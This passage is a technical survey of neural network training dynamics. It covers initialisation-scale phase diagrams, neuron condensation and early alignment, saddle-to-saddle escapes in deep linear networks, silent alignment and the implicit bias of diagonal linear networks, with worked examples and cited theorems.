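During this last stage, the network loses the direction it had found, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method with a data-independent kernel. The connection with the kernel regime comes from the output weights, whose average size grows from order one to about √w. Combined with the multiplier 1/w, this growth gives an effective multiplier of 1/√w, under which wide networks train with a fixed kernel.

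## Two-layer ReLU networks: regimes by the scale of each layer

The exponent γ describes networks whose weights all start with the same variance, but common initialisations give each layer its own variance. Luo and colleagues determined the regime of two-layer ReLU networks for any combination of the two variances. The regime depends on the overall scale of the initial weights and on the imbalance between the layers, so the regimes form areas in a plane, which the paper calls a phase diagram.

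### Two exponents

The network is f(x) = α Σ_i a_i φ(b_i·x), where φ is the ReLU. The output weights a_i start with standard deviation σ_a, and the entries of the input weights b_i with standard deviation σ_b. Appending a constant 1 to every input gives each neuron a bias. Now measure each weight in units of its initial standard deviation, so that a_i = σ_a ā_i and b_i = σ_b b̄_i, and measure time in units of σ_aσ_b. Gradient flow on the squared loss becomes

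dā_i/dt = −(S/R) · mean_k[r_k φ(b̄_i·x_k)],

db̄_i/dt = −S·R · mean_k[r_k ā_i φ′(b̄_i·x_k) x_k],

where r_k is the error on example k. All the rescaled weights start with variance 1, and only two numbers remain: the overall scale S = ασ_aσ_b and the imbalance R = σ_a/σ_b. Writing S = w^(−p) and R = w^(−q) gives the two exponents of the phase diagram. If both layers have variance w^(−γ) and α = 1, then p = γ and q = 0. A positive q means that the output weights start smaller than the input weights.

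Luo and colleagues classify the regimes by the greatest distance the input weights move from their initial values during training, divided by the weights' initial length. As the width grows, this ratio goes to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one in the critical regime and goes to infinity in the condensed regime. They exclude the output weights because the network is linear in them.

### Where the boundaries lie

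A rough estimate gives the boundaries. While all the weights are near their initial size, the w neurons together can produce an output of at most about wS = w^(1−p). For p < 1 this is enough to fit a target of order one with little change to the input weights.

For p > 1 some weights must grow, but it can be enough for only the output weights to grow. Gradient flow conserves a_i² − |b_i|² for each ReLU neuron, so if a_i starts much smaller than b_i, it can grow to about σ_b before b_i changes noticeably. By then the output can reach wασ_b² = w^(1−p+q), so training is also linear if q > p − 1. The critical regime is the line p = 1 for q ≤ 0 and the line q = p − 1 for q > 0. The condensed regime lies at larger p.

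The regime therefore depends on which layer's weights are shrunk. With α = 1 and input weights of order one, shrinking the output weights raises p and q together, so the network stays in the linear regime, where it keeps its random features and learns only how to combine them. Shrinking the input weights instead, with output weights of order one, leads to the condensed regime once p exceeds 1.

Luo and colleagues place the common initialisations as follows, with n₀ for the number of inputs:

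| Initialisation | σ_a | σ_b | α | p | q | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | √(1/w) | √(1/n₀) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Linear |
| He | √(2/w) | √(2/n₀) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Linear |
| Xavier | √(2/(w+1)) | √(2/(w+n₀)) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| NTK scaling | 1 | 1 | 1/√w | 1/2 | 0 | Linear |
| Mean-field scaling | 1 | 1 | 1/w | 1 | 0 | Critical |

He and Xavier initialization fall in different regimes because only Xavier shrinks the input weights as the width grows. At practical widths the difference can be small. With 784 inputs, as with images of handwritten digits, and width 1000, wασ_b² is 2.6 for He and 1.1 for Xavier. At width 100,000 it is 255 for He but only 2.0 for Xavier.

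### What the proofs cover

Luo and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the relative change goes to zero throughout the linear regime and to infinity throughout the condensed one. The theorem for the linear regime also shows that the loss decays exponentially. The theorem for the condensed regime assumes that training reaches a small loss, which does not always happen.

Experiments support the rest of the diagram. Luo and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four points with one input each, and measured how the relative change depended on width. It switched from shrinking with width to growing with width close to the predicted boundary. Experiments on handwritten digits gave similar results.

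The name "condensed" also comes from experiments. Beyond the boundary, the neurons that contributed noticeably to the output pointed in only a few directions, and they gathered more tightly as the width grew from 10³ to 10⁶. On the boundary, how tightly they gathered hardly depended on the width. For q = 0, the learned curve through the four points was jagged at p = 1/2, smooth at p = 1 and made of nearly straight pieces at p = 1.75.

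### Three layers

A network with three weight matrices has two hidden layers, which can behave differently. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width*, measured the relative change of each hidden layer's input weights separately. They gave the upper two matrices the same initial scale up to a constant, which again leaves two exponents: p describes the product of all three standard deviations and α, and q describes the ratio of the last standard deviation to the first. With equal variances and α = 1, p equals 3γ/2. Xavier initialisation has p = 3/2, which corresponds to γ = 1, the critical exponent of deep linear networks.

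At p = 1.1 and q = 0, both layers were in the linear regime. At p = 2.5 and q = 0.7, the relative change of the first matrix fell with the width w roughly as w^(−0.3), or by a factor of about four for a hundredfold increase in width, while that of the second hardly depended on the width. One layer can therefore train linearly while the next is close to critical. In other settings, Zhou and colleagues also found condensation in the second hidden layer.

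This diagram is based entirely on experiments with widths up to 10,000, and its boundaries are conjectures. It shows that a single label such as "lazy" may not describe a whole deep network.

### Why small neurons turn before they grow

When all the weights are very small, the network outputs almost zero, so the errors stay close to −y_k and the neurons do not affect one another. Each neuron then follows

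da/dt = b·D(b), db/dt = a D(b), with D(b) = mean_k[y_k φ′(b·x_k) x_k].

D(b) is a sum over the examples on which the neuron is active, divided by the total number of examples. For a neuron with |a| = |b| and direction u = b/|b|, the equations become

d ln|b|/dt = ±D·u, du/dt = ±(D − (D·u)u),

where the sign is that of a. Neither rate depends on the size of the neuron. Turning takes a time of a few times 1/|D| however small the neuron is, but growing from length ε to order one takes about ln(1/ε)/|D|.

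Suppose a neuron has a positive output weight, starts with length 10⁻⁶ at a right angle to D, and stays active on the same examples. It comes within 10 degrees of D at time 2.4/|D|, when its length is only about 6 × 10⁻⁶. It takes another 12/|D| to reach length one.

Neurons with a > 0 turn in the direction that increases u·D(u), the correlation of their output with the targets, and neurons with a < 0 turn in the direction that decreases it. A neuron can stop turning only where D(u) is parallel to u or where it is inactive on every example. For each set of active examples, D(u) is parallel to u along at most one line. All neurons follow the same equation, which has few stable directions, so many of them end up pointing in the same direction, as *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains.

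Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this early alignment for infinitely small weights in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves a version for small but finite weights that holds for all but a small fraction of neurons. The proof assumes that u·D(u) has no saddle on the sphere of directions. With the usual factor 1/√w on the weights, the required initial scale depends on the data but not on the width. For ReLU networks with more than two layers, a similar theory seems "widely open", according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026).

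### Two data points, two drops

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, trained 60 neurons with very small initial weights on two points, an input of −0.5 with target −1 and an input of 2 with target 1. Appending a constant 1 to each input gives the orthogonal vectors (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1).

Neurons with positive output weights that are active on the second point turn towards (2, 1), where |D| = 1.12. Neurons with negative output weights that are active on the first point turn towards (−0.5, 1), where |D| = 0.56. Growth takes about ln(1/ε)/|D|, so the second group should need twice as long. In the experiment, the loss first dropped after about 5,000 steps, once the positive group had grown. The weights then stayed near a second saddle until about step 11,000, with the network fitting one point and the negative group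 still tiny.

The final function is

f(x) = φ(2x + 1)/5 − φ(1 − x/2)/1.25,

which equals the output of a network with two neurons. A straight line also fits both points, but the sum of |a_i||b_i| over the neurons is 2 for the line and 1.34 for the learned function. This sum is half the smallest squared length of weights that represent the function in this way.

Boursier and colleagues proved that training from sufficiently small balanced weights follows the same sequence for any orthogonal inputs, except when the targets are degenerate. The neurons first align, then one group fits all the targets of one sign, training stalls at a saddle, and the other group fits the rest. The loss goes to zero, and as the initial scale shrinks, the solution approaches one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

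The theorem requires at least one neuron of each sign to start active on all the examples of that sign. With 20 positive examples, a random neuron has about a one in two million chance of meeting the requirement for the positive group, so the width must grow exponentially with the number of examples. With fewer neurons, the authors expect more groups and more saddles. Orthogonality prevents neurons from turning again as they grow. The experiments showed no intermediate saddle at larger initial scales within the mean-field regime.

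### Three data points, too few directions

Early alignment can also stop training from reaching a good solution. Consider the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1, which Boursier and Flammarion's theorem on such data covers. Two ReLU neurons can fit them exactly. With the constant 1 appended, the inputs all have positive inner products with one another, so every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on any of them turns towards the same vector:

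D = (1/3)[1·(−0.9, 1) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 1·(0.9, 1)] = (0, 0.7).

A neuron in this direction outputs the same constant whatever the original input. The whole group grows together until the network outputs the average target, 0.7, everywhere. The errors are then −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3.

Adding a neuron with a positive output weight that is active only on one outer point and the middle one would lower the loss, but no neuron points that way any more. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight, in any direction, either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged to first order. Training therefore ends at this point, however wide the network is.

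The theorem covers initial variances of λ²/w for small enough λ. This is γ = 1 with a small constant factor, so the failure can occur at the critical scale and at infinite width. This result does not contradict Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem, which requires smooth neurons. The gradient of a ReLU neuron jumps when the neuron switches on or off for an example, and these jumps can leave whole ranges of directions without neurons.

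Stopping short of a perfect fit can be useful when the targets contain noise. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied linear targets with random errors. They proved, under restrictive conditions on the data, that training from small initial weights ends near the ordinary least-squares fit if the number of examples exceeds about n₀³ ln n₀, whatever the width. In an experiment with five inputs and 10,000 neurons, networks fitted the noise exactly on small training sets but no longer did so at about 3,000 examples, where their test error fell close to the noise level. At 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons were nearly parallel to the least-squares solution, compared with 31% at 500.

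### Alternating between waiting and fitting

The drops in the two-point example follow a pattern that Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned into an algorithm for two-layer networks. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are near zero, and active ones. All neurons start dormant, and two steps alternate:

1. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, the average product of its output and the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet fitted. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active.
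2. The active neurons minimise the loss together until they stop moving. This changes the remaining errors, and hence the utilities of the dormant neurons.

The first step corresponds to a plateau and the second to a drop. A neuron of initial length ε whose output is quadratic in its weights, such as a ReLU neuron, needs an accumulated utility proportional to ln(1/ε). If the output is cubic, the required utility grows as 1/ε instead. For ε = 0.001, the required utilities are 6.9 and 999, respectively.

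Kunin and colleagues applied the scheme to addition modulo 20, using neurons that square their input. They encoded the numbers as shifts of a pattern made of three cosine waves with Fourier amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, from strongest to weakest, close to the predicted times. Because the largest possible utility grows with the cube of the amplitude, halving the amplitude makes the estimated wait eight times as long for neurons of the same size.

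Whether gradient flow follows this scheme in general is still open. Kunin and colleagues proved that it does for diagonal linear networks in the limit of vanishing initial weights. For ReLU networks, the three-point example shows that a useful direction may have no neurons left to activate.

### Condensation after a large start

With weight decay, neurons can also gather in a few directions when training starts in the kernel regime. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 ReLU neurons on four points from a function that two neurons can represent. The data loss reached its minimum after 447 passes through the data, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. By pass 16,000 the neurons had shrunk and nearly stopped changing in size, and by pass 80,000 they had formed two tight groups. The test loss fell late, as in grokking.

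Weight decay of strength λ keeps the training errors from vanishing. After the initial fit they are close to −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the NTK matrix, I the identity matrix and y the vector of targets. As the weights shrink, K shrinks and the errors grow, which strengthens the pull on the neurons' directions. This resembles early alignment, except that the neurons now move in response to the remaining errors rather than the full targets. Xu and colleagues prove parts of this process under assumptions taken partly from the experiments, so this is not a complete convergence proof.

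### Plateaus set by the target function

Long plateaus also occur without small initial weights if the target is hard to detect. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied targets that depend on only a few of n₀ random inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Such a target is a sum of products of inputs, for example z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. When the products are listed in some order, each one introduces some number of new inputs. The target's leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes this largest number as small as possible.

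The example has leap 1 because each product adds one new input. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent with a new training example at each step needs about n₀^(k−1) steps for leap k ≥ 2 and about n₀ steps for leap 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, z₁z₂z₃z₄ would take about a million steps, while z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ would take about a hundred, because the network can learn two of the four inputs from the first product, which reduces the leap to 2.

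The reason is the initial gradient. When the target is a product of k inputs, the gradient's correlation with the target along the relevant inputs is about n₀^(−(k−1)/2), or 0.001 for k = 4 and n₀ = 100, so a neuron of ordinary size turns very slowly. In the two-point example, D is of order one and the neurons turn quickly, but they start so small that they take a long time to grow. For two-layer ReLU networks, the delay from small weights grows only as ln(1/ε), while the delay from the target grows as a power of the number of inputs.

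Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus caused by small weights, but a high-leap target is still hard to learn. This is because kernel training gets harder as the target's degree grows, and the degree is at least as large as the leap.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the effect with 300 neurons, 100 inputs and a target made of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. Each product contains the previous one, so they add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs in turn. The loss fell in steps after waits of roughly n₀, n₀³, n₀³ and n₀⁴ updates. Their proof is narrower than this experiment. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth activation, layers trained one after the other and modified gradient steps, and it shows the sequence of saddles only when the leaps increase during training.

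## Deep linear networks as the initial weights shrink to zero

In a two-layer ReLU network, small initial weights can leave no neuron pointing in a useful direction, because neurons switch off on some examples. Linear neurons never switch off, so linear networks show the effect of small initial weights without this complication. Jacot and colleagues fixed the width, drew a weight vector θ₀ from a standard Gaussian, started gradient flow at εθ₀ and let ε go to zero. At any fixed time the weights then tend to zero, because the origin is a saddle. The weights therefore take longer to leave the origin as ε shrinks.

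### The loss near the origin

The loss is C(A) with A = W_L···W_1. When the weights are small, A is much smaller still, and

C(A) = C(0) + H(θ) + terms of degree 2L and higher, with H(θ) = ⟨G, W_L···W_1⟩.

Here G is the gradient ∇C(0), and the brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. Every term of the polynomial H has degree L, so the first L − 1 derivatives vanish at the origin and the saddle is strict only for L = 2. For a width-one network with target 1 and all weights equal to 0.1, the loss is lower than at the origin by about 0.01 for L = 2, 0.001 for L = 3 and 0.0001 for L = 4.

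Multiplying all the weights by ε multiplies the gradient of H by ε^(L−1). Gradient flow on H from εθ₀ therefore traces the same curve as from θ₀, shrunk by the factor ε, and takes 1/ε^(L−2) times as long. The time is unchanged for L = 2, but for L = 4, starting ten times closer to the origin makes it a hundred times longer.

### Escape times by depth

H decreases fastest when every weight matrix has rank one and the same norm u, neighbouring matrices line up, and the product points along the singular vectors of G with the largest singular value, s_1. In that case H = −s_1u^L, and gradient flow gives

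du/dt = s_1u^(L−1).

Growing from u = ε to a fixed size r then takes the time

- ln(r/ε)/s_1 for L = 2,
- (ε^(−(L−2)) − r^(−(L−2)))/((L − 2)s_1) for L > 2.

The table gives these times for s_1 = 1 and r = 0.5.

| Initial norm ε | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98 | 4,998 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 998 | 499,998 |

Depth also changes how the weights grow during the escape. In a two-layer network, every doubling of the weights takes the same time. In a deeper network, the weights hardly move for most of the plateau and then grow abruptly. Starting from 0.01, the first doubling takes up half of the plateau at L = 3 and three quarters at L = 4.

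Random weights don't start in the fastest direction, but Jacot and colleagues found that their escape times have the same orders, log(1/ε) for L = 2 and ε^(−(L−2)) for L > 2. They also trained networks of depth 2 and 4 on a noisy 10 × 10 target of rank 3, with the same learning rate. The runs lasted 100,000 steps at depth 2 and 1.5 million at depth 4, although the deeper network started with weights 25 times as large. The deeper network also had sharper transitions, as the growth equation predicts.

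The exponent depends on how many layers start small. If only r layers start at scale ε and the others start at order one, r replaces L in the growth equation. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves the corresponding law for networks with smooth activations.

### The first escape follows a width-one network

Theorem 2 of Jacot and colleagues describes the path of the first escape as well as its duration. It assumes that s_1 is strictly larger than the other singular values of G. For the squared loss, G is proportional to the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs, so typical data satisfy this. Let θ_ε(t) be the weights at time t after a start at εθ₀. The theorem states that there is a single gradient flow path θ¹(t) of a width-one network, the same for every random draw, and an escape time t_ε such that

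θ_ε(t_ε + t) → R·I(θ¹(t)) as ε → 0, for every t.

The operation I adds neurons with zero weights until the network has width w, and R rotates the hidden layers. Neither changes A. The statement holds with probability 1 for L ≤ 3 and with probability at least 1/2 for L > 3. So during the first escape, a network with a hundred neurons in each layer computes the same function as a network with one neuron per layer. The random draw affects only the rotation and the moment of escape.

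The proof starts near the origin, where H approximates the loss well. Under H, the direction of the weight vector moves downhill on the unit sphere, whatever the vector's length. It can stop only where the gradient points directly toward or away from the origin, or is zero. The rank-one directions described above are the minima. Rank-one directions for smaller singular values of G are also stopping points, but H can still decrease along the sphere from each of them, so a random start avoids them with probability 1.

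Once the direction of the weights is close to a minimum, the weights stay in a narrow cone around it until they reach a length that does not depend on ε. Within the cone, they grow at nearly the largest possible rate.

At that length, the terms of H are no longer enough. Jacot and colleagues therefore prove that every sufficiently fast escape path of H matches exactly one escape path of the full loss, and that the two paths converge near the origin. The fastest paths of H are straight rays. A width-one network contains such a ray and the matching path of the full loss. Adding neurons with zero weights turns this matching path into an escape path of the wide network, and because the match is unique, training follows it.

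The probability of 1/2 comes from points on the sphere where the gradient of H vanishes, such as a point where only one matrix is nonzero. Changing H there requires changing all the other L − 1 matrices together. For L = 3 there are two of these, so H has a descent direction at second order and the saddle is strict. For L = 4 there are three, so no descent direction appears at second order and the saddle is non-strict. Wendin and Altafini note that gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, but that this may not hold for non-strict ones.

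H is zero at all these points and can only fall during training, so training that starts with H < 0 cannot end at one of them. Flipping the sign of W_1 flips the sign of H, so half of all Gaussian draws start with H < 0. Balanced initial weights also avoid these points, because training preserves the balance and the origin is the only balanced saddle of H. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the true probability of avoiding these points is 1 at every depth. The bound of 1/2 reflects a gap in the proof, and they report no runs that got stuck.

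### Later saddles and the greedy search for a low rank

The width-one path ends at a point where the width-one network can improve no further. If this point doesn't already minimise the loss, it is a saddle of the wide network, and A has rank one there. For the rest of training, Jacot and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 3) that, with probability 1, the full training path converges as ε → 0 to a chain of gradient flow paths from saddle to saddle. Under this conjecture, the k-th path is that of a width-k network, up to rotation and added zero neurons, and it ends at a local minimum of that network. The chain stops at a global minimum or, with losses such as cross-entropy, goes to infinity.

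If the conjecture is true, training from vanishing weights amounts to an algorithm that trains a width-one network from almost zero until it stops improving, adds one neuron with tiny weights to each hidden layer, trains again, and repeats until the loss reaches its minimum. The algorithm is greedy because it raises the rank only when the current rank no longer suffices. It is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible rank, since a width-k network can end in a local minimum even though a better rank-k solution exists.

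Jacot and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with ordinary training on the task of recovering a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The network had depth 4, width 100 and γ = 2. During training, the loss plateaued near the origin, then near a rank-one saddle, then near a rank-two saddle, before the network reached a solution. In a two-dimensional projection of weight space, the training path ran close to the greedy algorithm's three paths.

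They also trained three networks from the same θ₀, scaled to different amplitudes. With the largest amplitude, the training loss fell, but the network didn't learn the low-rank structure. With smaller amplitudes, plateaus appeared and the error on the hidden entries fell too. Only the amplitude varied between runs, so it accounts for the difference.

### Why the proof stops at the second saddle

The Gaussian draw ensures that training starts from the origin in a generic direction, but the direction in which it approaches the rank-one saddle depends on the earlier part of training and could be a bad one. In the extreme case, the weights form an exact width-one network and all other neurons have zero weights and zero gradients, so the rank never rises above one. Jacot and colleagues point out that adding a little Gaussian noise to all the weights near each saddle would rule this out, but doing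 so changes the training algorithm.

In networks with L > 2, the loss also has a more complicated shape around the rank-one saddle than around the origin. It curves upwards in directions that only worsen the width-one solution. Training can leave only through directions in which the second derivative is zero, and along these the first L − 1 derivatives vanish, as they do at the origin. Because some directions are curved and others flat, the loss no longer behaves like a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree, and the scaling argument fails. In 2025, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* still listed as an open problem saddle-to-saddle dynamics through the whole of training, especially in deeper networks.

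### From vanishing weights to growing width

Jacot and colleagues separately conjecture that every γ > 1 behaves like this limit. Theorem 2 doesn't imply this, even for the first escape. The theorem guarantees that a small enough amplitude exists at each width, but gives no formula for it. With σ² = w^(−γ), the amplitude is w^(−γ/2), so the weights shrink only as the width grows. If the required amplitude shrinks faster than this, the theorem never applies.

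The main difficulty is that a wide network can start far from the origin even when γ > 1, because its middle layers contain so many weights. The singular values of each matrix are still small, of order σ√w, which suggests that σ√w plays the role of ε. Substituting it for ε in the escape time gives w^((γ−1)(L−2)/2), the same dependence on width as the rough estimate for the plateaus in networks of growing width. The three plateaus at γ = 2 also support the conjecture. A proof would have to show that the many tiny weights in the middle layers do not together disturb the escape.

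### Two-layer networks, where the whole sequence is known

For two layers, exact solutions replace the analysis of one saddle after another. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published the best-known ones in 2014. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and initial weights that are balanced and already aligned with the singular vectors of the target matrix. Each singular value s of the target then evolves separately. Its learned part z obeys

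dz/dt = 2z(s − z),

as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* summarises the result, and the solution is an S-shaped curve. For a target with the singular values 3, 2 and 1 and a start at z = ε², it gives these times:

| Singular value | Half learned, ε = 0.01 | Half learned, ε = 0.000001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
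| 2 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 2.2 |

With ε = 0.01, the first two rises overlap and the loss has no clear plateau between them. A smaller ε delays all three rises and moves them further apart, but doesn't change how long each one lasts. Clear plateaus in a two-layer network therefore require extremely small initial weights. In a depth-4 network with aligned weights and ε = 0.01, by contrast, the three values take about 1,700, 2,500 and 5,000 time units to emerge, while each rise lasts less than 2 time units.

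Random weights satisfy neither assumption. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that they are not balanced, and that weights that start at exactly zero are trivially balanced. An exact solution by Kenji Fukumizu from 1998 also requires balance.

Zhiyuan Li, Yuping Luo and Kaifeng Lyu reached a similar greedy description in 2020 by tracking the product A instead of the weights. According to Jacot and colleagues, the two results are almost equivalent for two-layer networks, but Li and co-authors needed balanced initial weights for deeper ones. Their proof likewise covers only the first step and assumes that training does not approach the later saddles from a bad direction.

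A theorem in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) covers all the steps for one kind of random start. The inputs are whitened, the output layer starts at zero, and the input layer starts as ε times a random matrix with orthonormal columns, so the hidden layer is no wider than the input. As ε → 0, the network at time τ·ln(1/ε) has learned exactly those singular values of the target that exceed 1/τ, provided it has enough neurons for them. Between jumps, it sits at a strict saddle. For ε = 0.000001, the singular values 3, 2 and 1 should appear at about 4.6, 6.9 and 13.8, close to the times in the table. Martin and colleagues present the theorem as a restatement of earlier results. It relies on a closed formula for the weights at all times, which does not exist for general random weights in deep networks.

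The new results concern networks in which the numbers of inputs, neurons and outputs grow in proportion. As they grow, the target's singular values get closer together, and the separate drops in the loss merge into a smooth decline. A loss curve without plateaus therefore does not prove that a network is training in the kernel regime.

### Silent alignment

During the first plateau the loss is flat, but the NTK changes a lot. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. The kernel aligns with the task while it is still tiny, and later grows without changing direction.

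Consider a two-layer network with input weights W, output weights a and the target s·β·x, where β is a unit vector and the inputs are whitened. While the output is close to zero, gradient flow reads

da/dt = sWβ, dW/dt = s·aβᵀ.

W changes only along β. The sum a + Wβ grows by the factor e^(st), which is about 20 at t = 3/s, while the parts of W at right angles to β keep their initial size. If the weights start near 0.001, the growing part is near 0.02 at that time and the output is only about 0.0004. The loss starts to fall noticeably later, at around ln(1000)/s, or 6.9/s. Alignment takes a time of order 1/s for any initial scale ε, but the time before the loss falls grows as ln(1/ε), so the gap between them widens as the initial weights shrink.

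For a network of depth L with a single output, Atanasov and colleagues derived the kernel after the layers have aligned:

K(x, x′) = u^(2(L−1)) [x·x′ + (L − 1)(β·x)(β·x′)].

In the kernel, the direction β counts L times as much as any other direction, and only the kernel's overall scale still changes. They show that when a kernel evolves in this way, the trained network computes the kernel regression solution with its final kernel, up to an error that vanishes with ε. So a network far from the kernel regime can end up as a kernel method, but its kernel depends on the data, and one has to train the network to find it.

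For L ≥ 3, alignment and the fall of the loss both take a time of order ε^(−(L−2)). This follows from the scaling of H, because the weights turn while they are still of order ε, and smaller weights move more slowly. Shrinking ε therefore does not make alignment earlier relative to the fall of the loss. The alignment is still silent, because weights of order ε change the loss by only about ε^L. In three-layer networks with 30 inputs and 50 neurons per hidden layer, Atanasov and colleagues found that, at every scale they tried, the first layer aligned before the loss had halved.

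Silent alignment depends strongly on the data. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the first layer initially aligns with Σβ instead of β. For example, if two inputs have variances 1 and 4 and the target weights them equally, the first layer turns towards (1, 4), which is 31 degrees away from β, and then turns back while the loss is falling. Theorem 2 still covers this case, because the width-one network makes the same turn, but the kernel no longer stops turning before the loss falls.

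A network with several outputs must meet a further condition, because it has to align with the weakest part of the target before it learns the strongest. For two layers, Atanasov and colleagues require 1/s_min to be much smaller than ln(s_max/ε²)/s_max, where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the target. If these are 1 and 100, ε² must be far below 10^(−41). Close singular values cause a different delay. Martin and colleagues proved that the squared error in the leading k directions falls at least as fast as e^(−2gt), up to a constant, where g is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. With a gap of 0.1, this bound takes 23 time units to fall a hundredfold.

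The effect also appears in nonlinear networks. When Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel reached its final orientation at about t = 50, while the loss only began to change at about t = 300. On small colour photographs, the final kernel predicted the network's outputs less accurately when the images were less whitened.

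### Noise from random samples

The results so far concern gradient flow on the full loss. Stochastic gradient descent samples examples at random, but this adds no noise at the origin because the gradient of every example is zero there. At later saddles, the same holds for neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are zero. Sampling noise therefore can't be relied on to push the weights out of a saddle early, and it is no substitute for the Gaussian noise that would rule out a bad approach.

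*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives the size of the noise during training. When the weights are balanced and aligned, each singular value evolves according to its own stochastic equation, and its noise is greatest shortly before the network has fully learned that value. If the targets are exact, the noise then fades and training ends at the same solution as gradient flow. With random errors in the targets, the noise persists and each learned value keeps fluctuating. Experiments without balanced or aligned weights showed the same qualitative pattern of noise.

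## Diagonal linear networks

For deep linear networks with full weight matrices, the sequence of saddles beyond the second one is still a conjecture. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own weights and shares no neurons with the others, which makes the whole path tractable. The network computes f(x) = β·x with the coefficients

β_i = u_i² − v_i².

This is linear regression with an unusual parametrization. All the u_i and v_i start at ε, so every coefficient starts at zero, although the weights are not at the saddle u = v = 0. With fewer examples than input dimensions, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data, and ε determines which of them training finds.

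### The function that gradient flow minimises

Let g_i be the derivative of the loss, half the sum of squared errors, with respect to β_i. The chain rule gives

du_i/dt = −2g_i u_i, dv_i/dt = 2g_i v_i.

The product u_i v_i therefore stays at ε², and u_i² + v_i² = √(β_i² + 4ε⁴). The coefficients follow

dβ_i/dt = −4√(β_i² + 4ε⁴) g_i.

The one-input linear network had the same kind of square root, but here each input has its own, so a coefficient that has grown changes faster than one near zero.

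Now let s_i be minus the integral of g_i over the training time so far. Then u_i = ε·e^(2s_i) and v_i = ε·e^(−2s_i), so

β_i = 2ε² sinh(4s_i).

Each g_i is a sum of errors multiplied by the inputs x_i of the examples. At the end of training, the vector s is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs. The same condition appears when one minimises a function Q(β) among exact fits: at the minimum, the gradient of Q must be a weighted sum of the training inputs. Woodworth and colleagues chose Q so that its derivative with respect to β_i is 4s_i, which equals arcsinh(β_i/(2ε²)). Integrating gives

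Q(β) = Σ_i [β_i arcsinh(β_i/(2ε²)) − √(β_i² + 4ε⁴) + 2ε²].

Since Q is convex, the condition is also sufficient. If gradient flow reaches zero error, it ends at the exact fit with the smallest Q.

For large ε, arcsinh(z) is close to z and Q is close to Σβ_i²/(4ε²), so training finds the fit with the smallest squared ℓ2 norm, Σβ_i². Regression with the initial kernel, 8ε² x·x′, has the same solution. For small ε, the logarithm in arcsinh takes over and

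Q ≈ Σ_i |β_i| [ln(1/ε²) + ln|β_i| − 1].

As ε goes to zero, the first term in the brackets dominates. This term is the same for every coefficient, so the expression becomes approximately proportional to the ℓ1 norm, Σ|β_i|. Minimising this norm favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero, and no fixed kernel has this bias.

### Two coefficients and one equation

With a single training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 2, exact fits satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The vector s must be a multiple of (1, 2), so β₁ = 2ε² sinh(z) and β₂ = 2ε² sinh(2z), and the condition β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 determines z.

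| ε | β₁ | β₂ | ℓ1 norm | Squared ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of large ε | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.990 |
| Limit of small ε | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ε = 1 the solution is already close to the ℓ2 limit and uses both inputs. At ε = 0.01 it relies almost entirely on the second input, which needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same output. For small ε, β₂ ≈ 1 requires e^(2z) ≈ 1/ε², so β₁ ≈ ε²e^z ≈ ε.

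### How small ε must be

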